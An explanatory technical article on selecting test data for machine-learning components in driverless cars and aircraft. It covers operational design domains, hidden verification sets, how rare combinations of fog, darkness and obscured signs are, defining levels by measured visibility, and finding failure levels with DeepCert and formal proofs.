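# Choosing test data that covers the operating conditions of a machine-learning system: extremes, hard combinations and what coverage proves

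## Operating conditions and why a random test set misses the hard ones

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. One such component is the part of a driverless car that finds road signs in camera images. Engineers build it for certain roads, weather and light, and whoever approves it does so only for those conditions. Before approval, somebody has to choose data that were not used in training and test the component on them.

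Test data is easy to draw at random from ordinary operation, but ordinary operation is mostly clear weather and clean signs. A random sample therefore contains hardly any half-hidden signs in fog at night, where a sign detector is more likely to fail, so safety engineers choose part of the test data deliberately. Most of the work on how to choose it comes from driving, with some from aviation and rail.

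### The operational design domain

The conditions that engineers design a system to operate in are called its operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, gives the usual definition, which is the set of operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is specifically designed. These can include weather and other environmental conditions, geography, time of day, and the kinds of traffic or road that the system needs or cannot handle.

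SAE, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, first issued J3016 in January 2014. That edition used the term "driving mode" for a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. In the 2016 edition, "operational design domain" (ODD) became the preferred term for many of the same uses. An ODD describes the circumstances around the car rather than what the car is doing, and a test set has to sample those circumstances.

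Some ODDs are very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature can rely on its map or follow the car ahead. It prompts the human to take over only if the lines stay obscured for longer. SAE notes that such a brief change does not necessarily put the vehicle outside its ODD, so the boundary of an ODD is less clear than the definition suggests.

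Makers of automated vehicles use the ODD to declare where and when a feature may operate. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the machine-learning part alone, which developers use to manage their data. Rail engineers have adopted the term for the situations that an automatic train has to handle. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the road sector, where engineers develop an ODD from scenarios, with its own approach for aircraft, which starts from the parameters of the data.

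### Three sets of data, and the argument they serve

Test results usually become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument holds only for that environment, so a test result supports the argument only to the extent that the test data match the conditions in which the system will work.

A group at the University of York has worked out how to build such an argument for a single machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe the method in six stages, from the scope of the safety claim to the installation of the finished model. They ask for three separate sets of data:

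- **Development data** are what the developers use to train the model and tune it.
- **Internal test data** are the developers' own check on the candidate models that come out of training. A poor result here can send them back to collect more data and train again.
- **Verification data** stay hidden from the developers, and the model meets them only after the developers have judged it fit for release.

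Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from the developers, even though the developers already hold back a test set of their own. If the developers learn that the verification data include a particular stop sign behind a particular branch, they can adjust the model until it gets that image right, yet it may be no better at signs behind branches in general. The image is then no longer useful for checking whether the model handles the whole class of failure. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for a log of the steps taken to keep the data hidden. For more critical models, they suggest that different engineers, or even a different organisation, do the verifying.

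The two test sets differ in purpose as well as in who may see them. People who gather verification data try to make the model fail in ways that could realistically happen in use. In the journal version of the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say the data must be accurate and relevant to the operating environment, but accept that problem cases will make up a larger share of it than of real driving.

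### The stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector that finds stop signs in frames from a car's video camera. The detector draws a box around each object and then labels it. Other parts of the car combine the results from many frames and decide whether to brake. The numbers come from a worked example, not a product, but a real project would need the same kind of reasoning.

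It starts from the hazard that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. The engineers ask how many misses per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many stop signs the car will encounter in that distance. They then work out the number of frames in which the car must detect each sign, and how far away detection has to start for the car to stop comfortably from its highest speed on a bad road surface. They therefore require the detector to correctly find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

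Machine-learning engineers do not normally train or score a detector in those terms, so Paterson and colleagues translate the three requirements into a common measure, *mean average precision*, and require at least 0.90.

A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Testers measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the predicted one sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. Each prediction also has a confidence score. If the tester accepts less confident predictions, the detector finds more of the real signs (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of its detections are right (lower precision). Average precision is the precision averaged over the whole range of recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The "mean" in mean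 average precision is taken over the classes of object, so for stop signs alone there is only one value, unless the tester also averages over several overlap thresholds.

A score of 0.90 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 90% of signs. The engineers still have to show that a model with that score meets the three original requirements.

A second requirement is that the detector must keep its 0.90 while six features of the environment vary over the ranges below. Each feature is a *dimension of variability*, meaning an operating condition that can change and may affect the model, and each value in the middle column is a *level*.

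| Dimension of variability | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

Domain experts help set the ranges, and the engineers have to justify the choice of features in the safety case. Even this small table gives 1,728 full combinations of levels.

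### How rare the hard combinations are

Take three conditions from the table and give them some rates. Say that fog occurs in 2% of images from ordinary driving, darkness in 25% and a half-hidden sign in 4%. These rates are illustrative and nobody measured them. If the three conditions are independent, the share of images in which they all meet is

0.02 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0002,

or 2 images in 10,000. The same multiplication gives the pairs.

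| Condition | Share of images | Expected number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 25% | 2,500 |
| Half-hidden sign | 4% | 400 |
| Fog | 2% | 200 |
| Darkness and half-hidden sign | 1% | 100 |
| Fog and darkness | 0.5% | 50 |
| Fog and half-hidden sign | 0.08% | 8 |
| All three | 0.02% | 2 |

Two is only the expected number. A random set of 10,000 images has about a 14% chance of containing no such image, and for a set of 1,000 the chance is 82%. A team that wanted about 100 of them would have to collect and label half a million images. If the sign must also be severely damaged, at an equally invented rate of 1%, the expected rate drops to 2 in a million. If the images come from video, the two may be neighbouring frames of the same sign on the same evening, which makes them effectively one case.

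The overall score on a random test set can also hide failures that the set contains. Suppose a detector is blind in fog and perfect otherwise, and it is tested on a drive past 1,000 stop signs, with 20 frames of each. If 20 of the signs are in fog, the detector misses 400 of the 20,000 frames. It scores 98% over all frames, which meets a 95% requirement, even though it missed 20 stop signs completely. If the testers apply the 95% requirement to each sign separately, they will see the failure, but this only works for conditions that appeared in the test.

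The multiplication assumes that the dimensions are independent, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that they are not. Their example is a car with its high beam on, in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. They conclude that data meant to represent normal operation are even less likely to include difficult combinations like this one. That is right for high beam and fog. Drivers tend to dip their lights in fog because it reflects the glare back at them, so multiplying the separate rates would overstate how often the two occur together.

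Assuming independence is less obviously right as a general rule, because some conditions tend to occur together. Fog, for example, often forms at night. If half of all foggy images were dark, instead of the quarter that independence implies, the foggy, dark, half-hidden sign would appear in 4 images per 10,000 instead of 2, which is still far too few to test on. Dependence can also lower the number, and the only way to know is to count how often the conditions occur together.

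Hawkins and colleagues stress that a car with its high beam on in fog is still within its ODD. An approval for that ODD therefore covers this case, however rarely it occurs, which is why they want verification data to concentrate on challenging conditions.

Paterson and colleagues turn this into two instructions for the stop-sign detector. The first is to add images at the extremes of the ranges. An *extreme* is a condition within the ODD but at or near its limit, such as thick fog or a sign with half its face covered. Even a single extreme, not combined with any other, can be underrepresented. In the worked example, too few of the collected images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

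The second instruction is to ask domain experts which combinations are known to be hard, either for human drivers or for autonomous systems already on the road, and to add images of those. The paper's example is fog combined with an obscured sign in low light, the combination calculated above at 2 in 10,000. Where real photographs are unavailable, the paper suggests altering existing images to add the missing features.

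However, the conditions that are hard for a model can differ from those that are hard for human drivers. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn against assuming that fog or rain will be hard for an image classifier just because it is hard for people. Their example is a picture of street art on a building, which a widely used detector labelled as a bus, a mistake few human drivers would make. The record of earlier autonomous systems therefore seems to deserve at least as much weight as drivers' intuition.

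### Stress sets and representative sets

A test set built to these instructions is a *stress set*, which deliberately over-represents extremes and hard combinations. AMLAS's verification data are a stress set. A *representative set* contains conditions in the proportions engineers expect in operation, so if 2% of driving happens in fog, about 2% of its images are foggy.

Paterson and colleagues write that verification data need not be complete, while the 2021 guidance requires verification evidence to show coverage of the dimensions of variability and their relevant combinations. These positions are compatible if the verification team chooses its images unevenly but still reports which conditions the images cover and which they miss.

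The same detector can score very differently on a representative test set and a stress set. Suppose it is right on 98% of ordinary images and on 60% of foggy, dark images with half-hidden signs. A representative set with 2 of these hard images in 10,000 gives an expected score of 97.99%, so the weakness doesn't show. A stress set with equal numbers of ordinary and hard images gives 79%. The 97.99% estimates how often the detector will be right in ordinary use. The 79% depends on the mix the test designer chose, so readers can learn little about the detector from it without separate scores for the ordinary and hard images.

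## Setting the conditions, their ranges and their levels

Testers can only report separate scores for ordinary and hard images if somebody has decided beforehand what counts as fog, or as a half-hidden sign. The stop-sign table contains the results of such decisions for six features. To produce a table like it, engineers work through roughly these steps:

1. List the features of the environment that could affect the model.
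2. Set the limits of each feature.
3. Divide each continuous feature, such as visibility, into levels.
4. Write down why the divisions fall where they do.
5. Mark the combinations of levels that cannot occur.

The team should set the conditions, ranges and levels before anyone collects the data. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, guidelines by engineers from rail, aerospace and automotive companies, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) ask for a rigorous specification of the dataset first, to prevent bias. A team that writes the specification afterwards already knows which conditions it has images of, and can choose levels to fit those images.

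### Listing the features

Teams can start from the taxonomies of driving conditions that standards bodies have published. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), which sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). It contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) then turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that standard.

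BSI's 2020 taxonomy is a minimum that users may extend. It classifies road signs by type, by whether their message can change and by whether they are permanent. It has no entry for signs that are bent or half covered by a branch, so the stop-sign detector would need extensions for two of its six features.

A camera component also depends on details that a taxonomy for whole vehicles leaves out. For image data, Cappi and colleagues suggest considering the viewing angle, the distance to the object, the number of pixels it fills and the sensor settings. The stop-sign table includes none of these, although the requirement to detect signs within 80 metres does limit the distance.

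A *cell* is a combination of one level from each feature. The six features already give 1,728 cells, and a seventh with three levels would raise that to 5,184. The team therefore cannot add every candidate feature, and it should record why it leaves any out. Air temperature, for instance, hardly changes how a sign looks, but it may still matter if frost forms on the lens.

Leaving out a dimension that matters is a common error. It is hard to notice because testers cannot sort results by a feature that nobody recorded. In an aviation example from Pai and Escorihuela, engineers describe take-off by airspeed and altitude alone. If the air is warmer than it was in the training data, the model can receive a pair of values that looks ordinary but calls for a different response. A monitor on the aircraft may also miss this, because it checks only the listed parameters.

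### Setting the limits

A detector that misses a sign in thick fog has failed only if the ODD includes such fog. Otherwise, the car should not have been driving itself in that fog. Pai and Escorihuela sort data by its position relative to the limits of an ODD. In their take-off example, the ODD of the machine-learning component runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

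| Category | Where the data lie | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside, away from the limits | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Two parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Two parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
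| Outlier | Outside the limits | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Apparently inside, because of a data error | The same point, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if a missing one were added | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter to be at its limit, but all its examples have two parameters at their limits. Its definition of "edge case" is also narrower than the common one, which covers any rare or surprising situation.

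Edge cases and feasible corner cases are extremes inside the ODD, and the component must handle them correctly. Outliers lie outside the ODD, and the surrounding system should keep them away from the component. For the stop-sign detector, a sign with half its face covered is an extreme, because 50% is the highest obscuration in the table. A sign with 80% covered is an outlier, so detecting or missing it doesn't affect whether the detector meets the requirement.

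Limits can turn out to be wrong. In the take-off example, heavier aircraft, such as cargo planes, can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the engineers meant to include them, the limit should have been Mach 0.5, and they might find this out only once the system is in service.

Pai and Escorihuela set the model's lower altitude limit at sea level because there are too few recordings of take-offs below it to train on. The component that contains the model keeps the wider range, so sea level is still an ordinary altitude for the component. The narrower limit is legitimate because it is explicit and the component can send take-offs below sea level to another function.

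The typical error is to copy the limits from the training set without restricting the system to operate within them. Suppose the foggiest training image has a visibility of 150 metres, so the team writes 150 metres into the specification as the minimum. If the car is still allowed to drive in thicker fog, the tests will leave out the same conditions as the training data.

The public draft of the international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet where it is deployed. ISO therefore wants an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. It also recommends test scenarios outside the boundary, to check that nobody can misuse the system there. Those scenarios check the fallback, so testers should keep the results separate from the detector's score inside the ODD.

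### Why a measured quantity is better than a label

The top fog level in the stop-sign table is "high". Two people labelling the same image may disagree about whether the fog is high or medium, and neither can tell whether even thicker fog is inside the ODD. Defining the levels by visibility in metres settles both questions, as long as someone measured the visibility.

BSI specifies wind in metres per second and rain in millimetres per hour, and suggests bands for both, such as "heavy" rain from 7.6 to 50 mm/h. Snow is harder to measure usefully, so BSI uses visibility as people judge it, with "heavy snow" for anything under 500 metres. For fog, BSI gives a unit but no bands. The unit is the *meteorological optical range*, the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. The same fog has the same value in daylight and in darkness.

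Users may replace BSI's bands with their own, and often should. In one of BSI's examples, a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm/h, which is near the bottom of the heavy band. Tests at 9 mm/h and 30 mm/h would both count as heavy rain, although the first would be close to an extreme of this ODD and the second well outside it.

A number also needs an explanation of how it was measured. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so BSI requires the time and area over which the intensity was averaged. For the same shower, a one-minute average from a rain gauge can differ from a weather radar average over a grid square, and the rain at the car may be much heavier than either.

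A sensor can receive different signals even when a well-defined measurement of the conditions gives the same value. The best evidence is the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), which draws on about two years of measurements at Cardington, England. Cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light) recorded fixed targets while other instruments recorded the weather.

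One analysis used measured raindrop sizes to calculate how much of a car radar's signal rain would absorb or scatter. Losses varied very widely at the same rainfall rate, because a few large drops and many small ones can contain the same amount of water but affect the radar differently. Rain at Cardington covered only part of the spread found across the UK. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the site being flat and never getting mountain rain. If they are right, a team could fill its "heavy rain" level with recordings from one flat site and still miss a kind of heavy rain that its sensor will encounter elsewhere. BSI lets users record the type of rain as well as its intensity, which would reveal this gap.

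On 20 October 2022, a lidar measured three identical targets at 16, 53 and 69 metres through a downpour, moderate rain and then fog. In nearly the same weather, the signal from one target could rise while another's fell and the third's did not change. Water on the sensor or target and small differences in viewing geometry both seem to affect the signal.

The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory conclude that existing taxonomies have too few parameters to explain how sensors respond to weather. They do not recommend adding parameters indefinitely, because people must be able to read an operational design domain (ODD) and the vehicle must be able to measure or estimate its conditions on the road. They ask engineers to accept some simplification and to state the uncertainty it leaves, including uncertainty about where the limit of safe operation lies. They compare uncertainty about that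 limit to driving on a road with too few speed-limit signs, where a better speedometer helps little. One of their remedies is to narrow the ODD until the remaining risk is negligible.

These findings concern radar and lidar, but the stop-sign detector uses a camera. Optical range suits a camera better than rainfall rate suits a radar because optical range directly measures the loss of visible light, though it doesn't account for dew on the lens.

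### Dividing fog into levels

The optical range makes it possible to work out what a level of fog does to the view of a sign. In uniform fog, every further metre removes the same proportion of the remaining light. If the visibility is *V* metres, the share of light that arrives directly over a distance of *d* metres is

0.05^(*d*/*V*).

The detector has to find signs from 80 metres away. At a visibility of 200 metres, the share of light that reaches the camera unscattered from that distance is 0.05^0.4, or 30%. At a visibility of 80 metres it is 5%, by definition. These shares give a reasonable idea of how much harder the task has become, but they are not detection rates, and they leave out the other light that fog scatters into the camera, which reduces contrast.

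Suppose the team sets the ODD's visibility limit at 80 metres and turns the four fog levels into bands. The bands and the image counts are invented.

| Level | Visibility | Share of light arriving over 80 m | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 1,000 m | Over 79% | 9,000 |
| Low | 500–1,000 m | 62–79% | 400 |
| Medium | 200–500 m | 30–62% | 140 |
| High | 80–200 m | 5–30% | 60 |

Every level contains images, so a report would count fog as fully covered. But the top band is so wide that six times as much light arrives at one end as at the other. If the team recorded all 60 images on two mornings when the visibility was between 150 and 200 metres, splitting the band would show that the rest of it has no images.

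| Part of the "high" band | Share of light arriving over 80 m | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 130–200 m | 16–30% | 60 |
| 100–130 m | 9–16% | 0 |
| 80–100 m | 5–9% | 0 |

The same images now cover four of the six levels. The two empty levels represent the worst fog in the ODD, where the detector is most likely to fail. If the images had only been labelled "high fog", nobody could have made the split or noticed that it was necessary.

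An open-ended top band is even worse. BSI's "heavy snow" covers any visibility below 500 metres, down to zero, and its highest rain band starts at 100 mm/h and has no upper limit. Before using such a band, a team has to close it at the limit of its system's ODD.

Developers should justify a set of levels by giving a reason to expect the model to behave much the same throughout each level. In the second table, the reason is that the light drops by a little under half from one end of each band to the other, which a reviewer can examine. Labelling the levels "low, medium and high" gives no such reason. Developers can also check the levels on development data by comparing the model's scores at the two ends of a level. If the scores differ a lot, the level is too coarse.

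Levels are best set before the first recording, so that they aren't fitted to the data at hand. For example, a team with 60 images at 150 to 200 metres has an obvious motive, though not necessarily a conscious one, to leave that top band undivided.

Finer levels give the team more cells to fill. Using six levels of fog instead of four increases the stop-sign table from 1,728 cells to 2,592, and refining any other feature enlarges it further. A simpler option is to keep the four levels but store the measured visibility with each image, so that a reviewer can see where the images cluster within a level.

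### Marking the combinations that cannot occur

Some cells describe conditions that no car will meet, and leaving them empty should not count against the test set's coverage. In the stop-sign table, glare has three angles besides "none", and ambient light can be dark. If the glare comes only from the sun, it cannot occur in the dark, which rules out three pairs of levels. Each pair appears in 144 cells, one for each combination of the other four features, so the team can cross out 432 cells, a quarter of the table.

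However, glare can also come from headlights. BSI lists street lights and the lights of oncoming vehicles as sources of artificial illumination. If the detector has to cope with those, the 432 cells are possible after all, and some of them will be among the hardest in the ODD. Crossing out a cell therefore needs a written reason, just as leaving out a feature does. Never having seen a combination is not a good enough reason, since a random sample seldom contains the hard ones.

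Teams also need to distinguish combinations of conditions that cannot occur from those the ODD excludes. One of BSI's sample ODDs allows motorways, except in rain. The car may well encounter rain on a motorway, so this combination belongs with the tests outside the ODD. BSI points out that a plain checklist cannot express such a rule, because it lists road type and rain separately. The exception has to be written as a sentence, and whoever builds the test set has to read it.

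### Deriving the domain from data

So far, experts have made all the decisions. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) show how to set out these decisions in tables. They start from a description of how people will use the system, then define the operating conditions of the whole system, and finally those of the machine-learning component, with a range and an expected distribution for each parameter. They tried this on a system that warns pilots of collisions, and the resulting operational design domain (ODD) was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. But the extra detail does not prove that the experts thought of everything, and they may find it very hard to foresee how one parameter limits another.

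Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recordings instead. Each recorded condition is a point in a space with one axis per parameter. After removing near-duplicates, they give every point a zone of influence, which has the value 1 at the point itself and fades towards 0 with distance. The zones are wide where points lie close together and narrow around isolated points. For any new condition, they combine the values *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that it receives from the *N* zones into a single score:

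score = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*_N).

A condition that receives 0.5 from each of two zones, and nothing from the rest, scores 0.75. If the engineers know of conditions outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby zones until those conditions score low. It then uses held-back recordings to set a threshold score, so that no more than a chosen share of similar recordings, such as 10%, should fall outside the ODD.

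Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shapes they knew. They compared it with the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. They measured each result's overlap with the true shape in the same way as for the sign detector's boxes. On a banana-shaped domain, the overlap was 0.78 for the new method and 0.34 for the hull. On a ring, the two were about equal, at 0.89 and 0.90.

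They then used recorded states from two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one vertical and one horizontal. Because the experts' ODD was already known, they could label a million new points for each version as inside or outside it. Over 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were inside. But at the 10% threshold it identified only 59% of the points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the domain. The 10% figure applies only to new conditions that resemble the recorded ones.

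This is a serious weakness when choosing test data. If a team derives the fog limit of the stop-sign detector from images that stop at 150 metres, the derived ODD will end near 150 metres, and the same images will appear to cover it completely. This is the same problem as with the copied limit, despite the better mathematics. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It therefore includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and omits valid ones that were not. They offer the method to support experts, not replace them.

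A team can have its experts write an operational design domain (ODD) first, then derive a second one from its recordings and compare the two. Recordings that fall outside the experts' ODD may mean that a limit is too tight or a rule does not hold. If the experts' ODD includes conditions missing from the recordings, such as fog with visibility between 80 and 150 metres, the team knows which images it still has to collect.

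## Testing the ends of each range

Once a team has set the limits of each condition, it has to test how the model performs near them. The standard method for checking limits in ordinary software works less well for a learned model, whose performance can fall gradually, drop suddenly or dip in the middle of a range. The team therefore has to measure performance at many levels between the two ends.

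### Limits in ordinary software and in learned models

Suppose the car's software hands control back to the driver when visibility drops below 80 metres. Programmers often get such comparisons wrong, for example by writing "80 or less" instead of "less than 80". Testers therefore use *boundary testing*, which means trying a value at the limit and one just to either side of it, in this case 79, 80 and 81 metres. A few tests are enough because the program treats every visibility above 80 metres in the same way. If it is right at 81 metres, it is very probably right at 150.

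The stop-sign detector's behaviour depends on a very large number of values learned in training, and it contains no comparison that switches its behaviour at 80 metres. By the formula for uniform fog, 5.2% of the light from a sign 80 metres away arrives directly when the visibility is 81 metres, and 4.8% when it is 79 metres. The two images would look almost identical, so testing both would add little.

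The limit still matters because the detector is most likely to fail in the thickest fog. Hawkins and colleagues tell the test team to examine cases on the boundaries.

What a good result at the limit proves depends on how performance changes across the range, which nobody knows beforehand. If performance falls steadily as the fog thickens, a detector that passes in the thickest fog should also pass in thinner fog. If it falls suddenly, testers who take large steps will know only that the drop is somewhere between two test points. If it falls and then recovers, the detector can pass at both ends and fail in the middle.

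### Drawing a performance curve

To find out, testers can vary one condition at a time:

1. Fix all the other conditions, for example a clean, uncovered sign 80 metres away in dry daylight.
2. Raise the chosen condition in small steps, from none to slightly beyond the ODD limit. Use the same scenes at every step if possible, so that a drop cannot come from harder scenes.
3. Plot the model's score at each step.
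4. Find the level at which the score drops below the requirement, and check whether it recovers and drops again.
5. Convert that level into the unit of the ODD and compare it with the limit.

Paterson and colleagues do this for fog, which is particularly hard for the sensors on their example car. They want to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. They plot mean average precision against a *perturbation level*, *ε*, which runs from 0 (no fog) to 1 (nothing but fog). The score falls as the fog thickens and drops below the required 0.90 once *ε* exceeds 0.5. They call the plot illustrative, so it does not describe a real detector.

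Paterson and colleagues say the team can argue that the requirement is met if 0.5 is higher than the levels expected in normal operation. Comparing 0.5 with the ODD limit is safer, because the approval also covers fog that is rare but allowed.

To make the comparison, the team has to convert *ε* into metres of visibility. At level *ε*, artificial fog replaces a share *ε* of each pixel's colour with the colour of the fog. A red pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes 0.9, 0.55 and 0.55 in white fog at *ε* = 0.5, which is pale pink. In real fog, scattered light replaces the light that does not arrive directly. If the artificial fog is a fair copy of this, the formula for uniform fog gives, for an object *d* metres away at a visibility of *V* metres,

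*ε* = 1 − 0.05^(*d*/*V*).

| Visibility | *ε* for a sign 80 m away | *ε* for a sign 20 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 500 m | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 346 m | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 80 m | 0.95 | 0.53 |

For a sign 80 metres away, the illustrative detector therefore stops meeting its requirement when visibility falls to about 346 metres. If the ODD allows visibility down to 80 metres, the detector fails over a large part of the permitted range. At that limit, it would meet the requirement only for signs within about 18 metres. A level of 0.5 is halfway along the scale, but the visibility it represents is far from the 80-metre limit.

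The team could then train the detector on more images of fog, or restrict the ODD to visibility above 350 metres. It could also make the car drive more slowly in fog, so that it doesn't need to detect signs from as far away.

Hawkins and colleagues insist on this kind of conversion. They note that an engineer learns very little about how a model will perform in rain from a proof that its answer stays the same under any change in pixel values below 0.06.

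*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that mean average precision does not directly give the share of objects a detector misses at the one confidence threshold the car will use. The stop-sign team should therefore draw a second curve showing the share of frames with a missed sign at that threshold, and compare it with the original requirement, which allows misses in 5% of frames.

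### How DeepCert finds the level at which a model fails

Paterson and colleagues suggest testing the detector in fog with a method called DeepCert. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The method can add haze or blur to an image, or change its contrast.

For each image, DeepCert searches for the level of haze at which the model's answer becomes wrong. It first checks the clear image, then tries *ε* = 0.5. If the model is still right, it tries 0.75, and if the model is wrong, it tries 0.25. Each test halves the remaining interval, so nine tests narrow it to less than 0.002. Once DeepCert has done this for every image, testers can plot the share of images that the model still gets right at each level of haze.

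Paterson, Wu and colleagues tried DeepCert on six models that classify German speed-limit signs. On clear images, the most accurate model was right 98.8% of the time and a similar model was right 98.4% of the time. The second model did better above a haze level of about 0.7, and also when the researchers changed the contrast. A team that chose between the two using only clear images would have picked the weaker model for thick haze.

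One of their results shows how a good score at an extreme can be misleading. Both models kept labelling one of the seven types of sign correctly however thick the haze became. At *ε* = 1 the image is a single solid colour, and both models give solid-colour images that sign's label, so their answers counted as correct even though the sign was no longer visible. Testers can catch this by checking what a model outputs for images that show nothing.

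DeepCert can also produce a mathematical proof with a program called Marabou. The program takes the neural network's equations, the haze formula and a maximum level *p*, and searches for any level between 0 and *p* at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If Marabou proves that no such level exists, the model labels the image correctly at every haze level up to *p*, including levels nobody tested. If it finds one, the testers have an example of a failure.

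These proofs showed that resistance to small pixel changes is a poor guide to resistance to haze. For one sign image, two models could both withstand arbitrary pixel changes of up to 0.002, but one gave the right label up to a haze level of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues ran the proofs only on their smallest models, with 30 images from each of two datasets, all 32 pixels square. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues wrote that such methods still did not scale to many of the networks used in industry. A proof covers only the images it was run on and only haze that follows the formula. DeepCert does not check whether a detector draws its boxes in the right place, so the stop-sign team would need another method for that.

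### Failures between the two ends

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rain or snow. Testers try evenly spaced values across the range, and the model is safe at all but three of them. If the testers had tried only the coldest and warmest temperatures, or only dry weather and the heaviest rain, they could easily have missed all three. Hawkins and colleagues advise gathering more data around each of these points to find the exact conditions that cause the failures.

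Evenly spaced tests can miss failures as well. Suppose the testers try every whole degree from −10 to 40 °C, and the model fails in several narrow stretches, each 0.2 degrees wide. Each stretch has a one in five chance of containing a tested temperature, so three failures would suggest about 15 such stretches, most of them still unknown. Extra tests around the three known points would show how wide those stretches are, but the testers would also need smaller steps elsewhere to find the others.

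Paterson, Wu and colleagues found a real case of this in their second dataset, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. As they added haze to a picture of a truck, the model's answer changed several times.

| Haze level | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Truck |
| 0.0723 | Car |
| 0.15 | Car |
| 0.18 | Truck |
| 0.20 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

DeepCert's search gave 0.365 as the level at which the model first failed. The model was wrong at 0.5 but right at 0.25, so the search never tested anything below 0.25. Halving the interval finds the first failure only if the model stays wrong at every level above it. Marabou covered the whole interval and found an earlier failure at 0.0723, about a fifth of the level DeepCert's search found.

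The truck example shows that such failures occur in real networks, including in light haze, where testers might not expect them. It does not show that they are common, because the model was weak, with only 49% accuracy on clear images, and the search and the proof gave the same results on all 30 traffic-sign images. Where a proof is impractical, testing at small, regular steps is slower than halving the interval but much less likely to miss a failure of this size.

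### Measured losses in bad weather and at night

Most experiments on real driving images compare a few broad conditions instead of drawing a full curve. Many use *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of 4,006 images recorded in Switzerland and divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers made each recording under only one of these conditions, so the foggy images show daytime fog without rain or snow. They kept only the parts in which the condition was intense.

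Sakaridis and colleagues tested models that label every pixel in an image as road, sign, person and so on. Each model's score measured the overlap between the labelled areas and the true ones, averaged over 19 classes. One model, HRNet, scored 80.4% on a standard set of clear daytime images. When trained only on clear images, it scored 44.8% in rain, 38.4% in fog, 35.1% in snow and 20.6% at night. After training on all four difficult conditions, it scored between 74% and 78% in fog, rain and snow, and 65.3% at night. Much of the loss therefore came from missing training data, but night remained the hardest condition.

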